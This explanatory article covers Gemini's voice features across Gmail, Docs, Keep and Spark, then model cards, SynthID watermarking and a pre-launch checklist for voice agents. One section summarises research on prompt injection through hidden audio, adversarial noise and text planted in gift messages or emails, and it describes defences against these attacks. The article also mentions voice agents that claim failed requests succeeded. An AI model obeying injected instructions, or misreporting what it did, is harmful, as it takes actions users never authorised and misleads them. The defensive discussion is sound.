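| Gmail, through Gmail Live | Find details in emails and answer follow-up questions | A transcript and links to the source emails |
| Gmail, through Gemini Live | Search, summarise, star, archive or delete emails | The inbox itself |
| Docs, through Docs Live | Draft and format a new document | A recap of the information before the draft |
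| Sheets, through Spark | Include a spreadsheet in a longer job | The finished spreadsheet |
| Drive, through Docs Live or Spark | Use stored files as source material | The recap in Docs Live, or the finished work |
| Keep, through Keep Live | Create notes and lists, add to them, tick off items | A preview within a few seconds |

Users can work with Gmail by voice through Gmail Live or Gemini Live. Gmail Live opens from an icon in Gmail's search bar and finds information in messages, such as a flight's gate number. Gemini Live opens from the Gemini app and can also change the inbox, so an AI Plus subscriber would use it to clear out newsletters by voice.

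Neither Kim's nor Joshi's announcement lists sending email among the things a user can do by voice. Gmail's drafting tool can write a reply from a typed prompt, and Tom's Guide's *How to use Google's new "Docs Live" voice feature* suggests using Docs Live to dictate emails. The user can then read the draft and press "Send". Leaving that step to the user is useful because, unlike most mistakes in an inbox, an email can't be undone once someone has read it.

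To use Docs Live, the user taps "Create with voice" in the Docs app and describes the document. They can ramble or change their mind. The model organises the ideas and can suggest an outline or a different tone. With the user's permission, it also takes details from Gmail, Drive, Chat and the web. Android Authority points out that it can combine facts from an email with a file in Drive, which saves copying between apps.

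Keep Live does something similar for short notes. When a user asks for the "ingredients for pesto pasta", it works out the ingredients and adds them to a shopping list. If the user already has a grocery list and mentions bananas, it adds them to that list instead of creating a second one. Keep Live can make several notes in one session.

People who only want clean text may be better off with Rambler, a dictation feature in Gboard, Google's phone keyboard. It runs on Gemini 3.5 Transcribe, removes "um" and "uh", and lets the user correct spelling or change the style by voice. Keep Live, by contrast, can add things the user didn't say, such as pine nuts. In August, Google also planned to bring this kind of dictation to text fields in Chrome.

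#### Where the user gets to confirm

The features differ in how much they show the user before acting. Docs Live needs permission to use other apps and recaps the information before it writes. Keep Live makes the change, then shows a preview, which is reasonable for a shopping list. Joshi's announcement doesn't mention a confirmation step for deleting or archiving emails.

Before saying "Delete the emails from the furniture shop", a user can ask, "Which emails do I have from the furniture shop?" and listen to the list, since the deletion could also remove a receipt or a delivery notice. Archiving is safer when the user isn't sure, because it only takes the message out of the inbox.

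### One school trip across several apps

Suppose a parent is preparing for a school trip, with the details in an email from the school and a list of volunteer parent drivers in Google Drive. With AI Pro and an Android phone, the parent can use all three voice features in turn. The trip is invented, but the first two questions come from Engadget's report.

| App | What the parent says | What the parent checks |
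|---|---|---|
| Gmail Live | "When is my kid's next school event?" | That the linked email is from this year |
| Gmail Live | "Does he need to bring anything for the field trip?" | That the list in the email matches the answer |
| Keep Live | "Make a packing list with a raincoat, a packed lunch and the signed form." | The preview of the list |
| Docs Live | "Write a one-page plan for the parents who are driving. Use the school's email and the list of drivers." | That the recap has the right date and drivers |
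| Gmail, by hand | Nothing | The draft and the recipients, before sending the plan |

The parent carries some of the information from one app to the next. For example, Gmail Live finds the raincoat in the email, and the parent repeats it to Keep Live. This takes longer than handing over the whole job, but the parent might notice that the email is about last year's trip. Otherwise, the wrong date could end up in the driving plan and on several other families' calendars.

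Subscribers with access to Spark can delegate more tasks through Gemini Live. In Joshi's example, a user making coffee asks, "What does my day look like?" Gemini summarises the morning and mentions some school newsletters and sports schedules. The user then asks it to find the event invitations and create family calendar events that include driving times. Gemini passes this to Spark, which does it in the background while the user gets ready.

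To carry out this request, Spark has to tell an invitation from an advertisement, choose the right date if the email contains two, and decide where the drive starts. It also has to work out when the drive takes place, because a 15-minute trip on Sunday may take 35 minutes on a Monday morning. A more precise request, such as "Add only the events for Aaron's class, and work out the drive from home for the actual start time," leaves Spark less to guess.

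The spoken reply comes before the work is finished, so "I'll take care of that" doesn't mean the events are in the calendar. The parent has to open Calendar later and compare each new event with its email. They should wait to add guests until they have checked the events, because Calendar can send invitations, and a wrong date is harder to correct once others have received it.

For one trip, using the separate apps may be just as quick as using Spark and checking its work. Spark is more useful for a whole season of football matches. Twenty events also mean more chances for an error, but the parent can check them all against the club's schedule in one pass.

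#### Too many names

Google's claim that people never need to know which tool to use, because Gemini Live picks it for them, is partly true within Gemini Live. But Gmail, Docs and Keep each have their own Live feature with its own icon, and users still have to know that Gmail Live finds emails while Gemini Live can delete them. 何 reported criticism of the growing number of names, such as Spark and Daily Brief, in different parts of the Gemini app. The critics compared it to a complicated control panel and said ChatGPT and Claude have similar problems.

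The subscription plans add to the confusion because they include different features. Choosing the right tool automatically doesn't help much if the user's plan doesn't include it. An AI Plus subscriber can get a Daily Brief in the United States but can't assign tasks to Spark, and can use voice in Keep but not in Docs.

### Reviews, mistakes and how to undo them

Hands-on reviewers have praised Gemini Live's convenience. Snyder (2026), in *I barely use Gemini's default chatbot after trying the new Gemini Live*, found the redesigned voice mode finally useful for everyday questions. The review dates from June, so its praise applies to the new interface and the March model. Keverenge's translation test in September also found a practical use for Gemini Live, but it covered only one language pair. Neither review reports how often Extended Thinking picks the wrong email.

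The best evidence on errors comes from the voice agent tests by Ray and colleagues and Artificial Analysis, in which agents misheard names or spoke as if failed requests had succeeded. The same could happen in these apps. An app could search for Erin when the user said Aaron, and Gemini Live could say it has archived an email that is still in the inbox.

In Gmail Live, the transcript and the links can help show why an answer is wrong. If the transcript says "Erin", the system probably misheard the name, and the user can repeat it with a surname or a subject. If the transcript is right but the linked email is about another trip, the problem is more likely in the search, and adding a month or the school's name should help. If both are right but the answer is wrong, the model has misread the email. In all three cases, the email is a better guide than the transcript, which may not exactly match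 what the model heard.

Most wrong actions in these apps can be undone if the user notices them in time:

| Mistake | How to notice it | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Live deletes the wrong email | Look in Gmail's Trash | Move it back within 30 days |
| Gemini Live archives the wrong email | Look in All Mail or search for it | Move it back to the inbox |
| Docs Live uses the wrong file | Check names, dates and figures in the recap | Correct it before the draft, or delete the draft and start again |
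| Keep Live changes the wrong list | Read the preview | Ask Keep Live to change it back, or edit it by hand |
| Spark changes an existing document | Look at the document's version history | Restore an earlier version |
| Spark creates a wrong calendar event | Compare the event with the email | Delete the event and tell anyone who was invited |

Version history is useful when the user doesn't know what has changed. Google's help page explains how to see who changed a file and how to restore an earlier version. If Spark works through the user's account, its changes may appear under the user's name, so the time of a change may be more helpful than the name in identifying them. Restoring an old version removes any good changes made since then. In a shared document, it is often better to copy only the missing paragraph from the old version.

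Omissions are hard to notice because nothing looks wrong when a Gemini Live summary leaves out an email or a Daily Brief leaves out a dentist appointment. For the first week or two, a user can compare the brief with the calendar every morning. After that, it is still worth checking the calendar on days when missing something would matter.

Scheduled jobs need a check at the start because they can repeat the same error. Joshi's example is a weekly high-protein vegetarian menu with a shopping list, based on recipes saved in Docs. If Spark uses an old recipe with chicken stock, the stock could be on the list every week. Users can catch an error like this by reading the first menu and list closely. After correcting the instructions, they can check the next menu and list to see whether the correction worked.

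## Checking safety, watermarking and privacy before deployment

A business that builds its own agent on the 3.8 models has to decide for itself what the agent may do, since it doesn't get the previews and recaps that Google puts into Docs and Keep. It first needs to know what Google has tested. Google publishes this in model cards, which are short documents on a model's intended uses, known limitations and safety checks. Google DeepMind's list of these, *Model cards*, has one entry for Gemini 3.8 Audio, updated on 24 September 2026. It covers Gemini 3.8 Live, Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking and the two 3.8 text-to-speech models, so readers need to check which of the four each limitation or test result applies to. The cards for the March and August audio models show what Google usually includes and leaves out.

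### What Google's audio cards cover

A voice model is usually built on a general-purpose model, but developers can't tell which one from the voice model's name. Google built the March voice model and the 3.5 audio models on Gemini 3 Pro. It built the text model Gemini 3.8 Flash on Gemini 3.7 Flash, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026). The 3.8 voice models could come from either line, so developers can look for "Model dependencies" on the voice models' card.

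What a model knows depends partly on its base model. The August model card gives the 3.5 audio models a knowledge cutoff of January 2025. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* gives a cutoff of March 2026, though only for some subjects. An agent with the earlier cutoff wouldn't know that a manufacturer recalled a sofa in the summer of 2025 unless the shop put the recall in the agent's instructions.

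The most specific limitations on the August model card concern the translation model. Google DeepMind warns that this model's voice may change after a long pause, or stay the same when several people speak in quick succession. The model can also misidentify the language of someone with a non-native accent. The 3.8 models may not share these faults, but a shop can check for them in a few test calls with long pauses and two speakers.

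For content safety, *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live*, the March model's card, lists six kinds of output that Google tries to prevent:

- child sexual abuse material
- hate speech
- dangerous content, such as encouraging suicide
- harassment
- sexually explicit content
- medical advice that contradicts the scientific consensus

Google tested the model during and after training, had specialist teams examine it, and reviewed it before release. But neither the March card nor the August card includes content-safety results, such as how often the model refused a harmful request or gave bad medical advice. The most useful addition to the 3.8 card would be separate results for each live model in spoken conversation. A pharmacy would still need to test its own agent with the questions its customers ask.

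Both older cards refer readers to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) for risks and mitigations. That card came out four months before the March voice model. Google also revises its cards. The June version of Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Audio (Live Translate) Model Card* (2026) covered only translation, and the August version added transcription. A business that relies on a card for its risk assessment should keep a dated copy.

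### How Google rules out severe risks

Google's Frontier Safety Framework addresses much larger-scale harms, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. It sets thresholds called Critical Capability Levels, which Google DeepMind defines in its Gemini 3 Pro safety report as levels at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without mitigations. The framework also covers harmful manipulation and AI research, and takes an exploratory approach to misalignment, the risk that a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend.

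Google did not put the 3.5 audio models through the whole assessment. The August card argues by comparison:

1. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.7 Flash were Google's most generally capable models at the time.
2. Neither reached a Critical Capability Level, or a level in a second set of thresholds called Tracked Capability Levels.
3. The audio models add no meaningful new capability relevant to those thresholds, and perform no materially better than the two stronger models.
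4. The audio models are therefore unlikely to reach a Critical Capability Level either.

This is a reasonable way to assess the risk of helping someone make biological weapons. If a stronger model can't give dangerous help in writing, a weaker one is unlikely to give it in speech. But the conclusion depends on the third step, and the card doesn't describe the assessments behind that step.

In the March card, Google made a simpler argument, based only on Gemini 3.1 Flash Live being less capable than Gemini 3.1 Pro. That argument was incomplete, because a model can be weaker overall and still be better at one dangerous task. The August wording covers that case, provided that Google tested for abilities that come from speech.

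Google could make the same argument for the 3.8 models, but it would need more support because the 3.5 audio models only translate and transcribe, while Extended Thinking holds conversations, reasons at length and makes function calls. Readers can check the 3.8 card for the models Google used as comparisons and for any test that used spoken conversation.

### What the comparison can miss about speech

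Persuasion is the clearest example. Google assesses its strongest models for harmful manipulation, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) devotes about 15 pages to the subject, including a section on independent external tests. The report's chapter on safeguards against misuse has sections on cyberattacks and on chemical and biological harm, but none on manipulation.

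Results from written conversations may not hold for speech, because a voice can sound worried or friendly and a caller can't reread a sentence before answering. Researchers could measure the difference by having one group read an argument and another hear it from a voice model, then comparing how many people in each group change their minds. If 20% change their minds after reading and 26% after listening, the voice has added six percentage points that a text-only test would miss.

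The thresholds also don't cover small-scale harm. An agent that pressures elderly customers into buying warranties they don't need would fall far below a Critical Capability Level, but the shop would still be responsible for the harm.

The risk of impersonation differs among the four models on the 3.8 card. Developers who use the live models choose from a set of ready-made voices. With Gemini 3.8 Flash TTS, they can describe a new voice and adjust its accent, age and pitch, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini Audio*. That makes it easier to imitate a type of person, such as an elderly man from Glasgow. But a scammer could use a ready-made voice to claim to be calling from a bank's fraud department. Google's usage policy forbids deceptive impersonation, which gives Google grounds to close an account but doesn't show how readily a model will impersonate someone.

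Emotional reliance can take weeks to develop, so a test of single conversations can't detect it. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. At first, voice seemed better than text at reducing loneliness and dependence, but the advantage shrank among heavy users. The study didn't test Google's models. Reliance is a minor concern for a shop's order line, but the developer of a companion app or a daily tutor should track how long people use it and whether that time keeps growing.

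### How SynthID marks speech

Google marks all speech from its audio models with SynthID, an inaudible watermark. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS* describes the watermark as woven into the audio, so renaming the file or deleting its metadata doesn't remove it.

When Google DeepMind introduced the audio watermark in 2023, it said the software turns the sound wave into a spectrogram (a picture of how strong each frequency is at each moment), makes small changes to the picture, and turns it back into sound. People can't hear the changes, but a trained detector can find them. Someone with a suspicious recording can upload it to the Gemini app and ask whether Google AI made it.

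Google has said that the watermark survives added noise, MP3 compression and changes of speed. DeepMind's audio page gives no detection rates for the harder cases of phone calls and speech re-recorded through a loudspeaker. Digital audio can carry frequencies up to half its sampling rate, which is 12,000 hertz for the live models' speech and 4,000 hertz for an ordinary phone line. An ordinary phone call therefore removes the upper two thirds of the speech's frequency range, along with any part of the watermark there.

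Tests of other audio watermarks give reason for caution. *How Robust Is Audio Watermarking in Generative AI Models?* (Wen et al., 2025) tested nine open-source watermarking methods against 22 types of distortion, including signal processing, physical effects and processing by other AI models. None of the methods survived every distortion. SynthID for audio wasn't tested because it isn't open, so it may do better or worse.

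A developer can test whether the watermark survives a phone call by saving 100 of the agent's replies, playing them through a real call, and running the detector on the recordings. If the detector finds the watermark in all 100, it is probably lost in fewer than 3% of replies.

#### What a missing mark proves

The less reliable the detector, the less a missing watermark reveals about where a recording came from. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 50% chance that a recorded voice came from a Google model and a 50% chance that it came from a human, and that the detector never finds a watermark in human speech.

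| How often the detector finds the mark in recordings of Google's voices | Chance that an unmarked recording is still a Google voice |
|---|---|
| 95% | 5% |
| 60% | 29% |
| 0% | 50% |

If phone lines usually destroy the SynthID watermark, the investigator can infer almost nothing from its absence. Even a perfect detector couldn't show that the speaker was human, because the voice could come from another company's model that doesn't use SynthID.

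A detected watermark is much stronger evidence that Google AI created or edited some of the audio, but it doesn't show who made the recording or whether the words are true. A recording of a shop's support call will normally contain marked speech from the agent and unmarked speech from the customer, so the investigator also needs to know which part has the mark.

### When the agent obeys the wrong voice

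A voice model's audio input doesn't indicate which speaker has the right to cancel an order. The live models' ability to ignore background chatter helps when the microphone picks up other people by accident, but it is a weak defence against someone who is trying to fool the model.

Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2025) showed in *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* that specially designed background noise could make an audio model carry out a command, such as changing a calendar event, and that other noise made its answers worse. The attacks also worked when the researchers played the noise through the air, so they could affect an innocent user talking to the model nearby.

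In *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) hid instructions in audio that sounded normal to people and tested the attack on 13 models. Average success rates ranged from 79% to 96%, depending on the kind of misbehaviour. The attacks also got commercial voice agents from Microsoft and Mistral to take actions their users hadn't authorised. These results don't give a success rate for the 3.8 models, but they show that teams can't assume a person in the room would notice an attack.

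Misleading instructions can also arrive as text. If a shop's lookup function returns an order with a gift message, the model reads any instructions the message's writer included.

Most of the good evidence on safeguards comes from text agents. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, tested an agent that read emails containing hidden instructions. Several defences worked against a fixed set of attacks but did much worse once the attackers adapted to them. Training Gemini on such attacks made it more resistant, though not immune. In its model card for Gemini 3.7 Flash, Google DeepMind says it is still working to improve resistance to jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safety rules.

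In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) put ordinary software around the model to control which actions untrusted data could influence. The protected system completed 77% of the test tasks, compared with 84% for an unprotected one. A shop would probably accept the lower completion rate for refunds, since it can send the failed cases to its staff.

Attackers can also keep trying. If a trick has a 1% chance of working on each call and the calls are independent, someone who makes 100 calls has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). A written instruction to ignore other voices may lower the success rate per call, but the agent also needs limits that still apply when a trick works.

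Before launch, the developer should run test calls with a television on, a second person giving orders, and an instruction in a gift message. The developer can then check the function call log, rather than the transcript, for anything the agent did that the caller hadn't asked for.

### A checklist before launch

1. **Keep the permanent key off customers' devices.** Anyone who extracts the key from an app can use the Live API at the developer's expense. The developer's server should issue the short-lived tokens for such apps only after the user has logged in. By default, Google's tokens give the app one minute to start a session and 30 minutes to use it. The developer should also lock each token to a model and its settings, or a user could replace the shop's instructions with their own. Agents that answer ordinary phone calls don't need these tokens because the shop's server makes the connection.

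2. **Limit what each function can do.** The order lookup should return only the verified caller's orders, and the refund function should reject anything above a set amount. The shop's software has to enforce both rules, because a misled model can ignore its instructions. A function that accepts any database command is too powerful for a voice agent, however convenient it is during development.

3. **Get confirmation before anything irreversible.** The shop's software should save the proposed action, such as "refund £240 for order 4172 to the original card", and carry out exactly that once the customer agrees. If the amount changes, the customer has to confirm again. A spoken "yes" is enough for a small refund. For a large one, a text message to the number already on file is safer, because a voice in the background can also say yes.

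4. **Tell callers that they are talking to an AI.** The watermark can't do this because callers can't hear it. The phone system should play a fixed sentence before it connects the model, so that the disclosure doesn't depend on the model remembering it. The caller needs to hear it again if a human employee transfers the call to the agent. The EU's AI Act requires disclosure unless it is obvious that the person is dealing with an AI. In the United States, the Federal Communications Commission ruled in 2024 that the robocall law covers AI-generated voices, so businesses generally need consent before they use one to call people.

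5. **Get consent before the audio leaves the building.** Some places, including California, require everyone on a confidential call to agree to a recording. The agent sends the caller's voice to Google even if the shop keeps no recording, so the announcement should mention the outside company and come before the stream opens. This is a live legal question. In *Ambriz v. Google*, callers to companies such as Verizon accused Google of listening in through its customer service AI. A federal judge in California let the case go ahead in February 2025, partly because Google was allegedly capable of using the calls for its own purposes. A lawyer should check the wording for each place the shop takes calls from.

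6. **Use the paid service for real customers, including in tests.** Under the Gemini API's terms, Google can use conversations on the unpaid service to improve its products, and human reviewers may read them. The terms tell developers not to submit personal information there. On the paid service, Google doesn't use the conversations for that purpose, but it keeps them for a limited time to detect abuse. In the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, the paid data rules apply to both. Developers elsewhere could easily make a mistake by replaying recorded customer calls through a free account to compare the two models. They should use actors and invented orders, or turn on billing first.

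7. **Check who is allowed to use the app.** Google's terms for the Gemini API have barred developers from using it in services aimed at, or likely to attract, people under 18. The homework tutor in the previous examples would break that rule if its pupils were children. Its developer needs to read the current terms, and may need a separate agreement with Google, before choosing between the two models.
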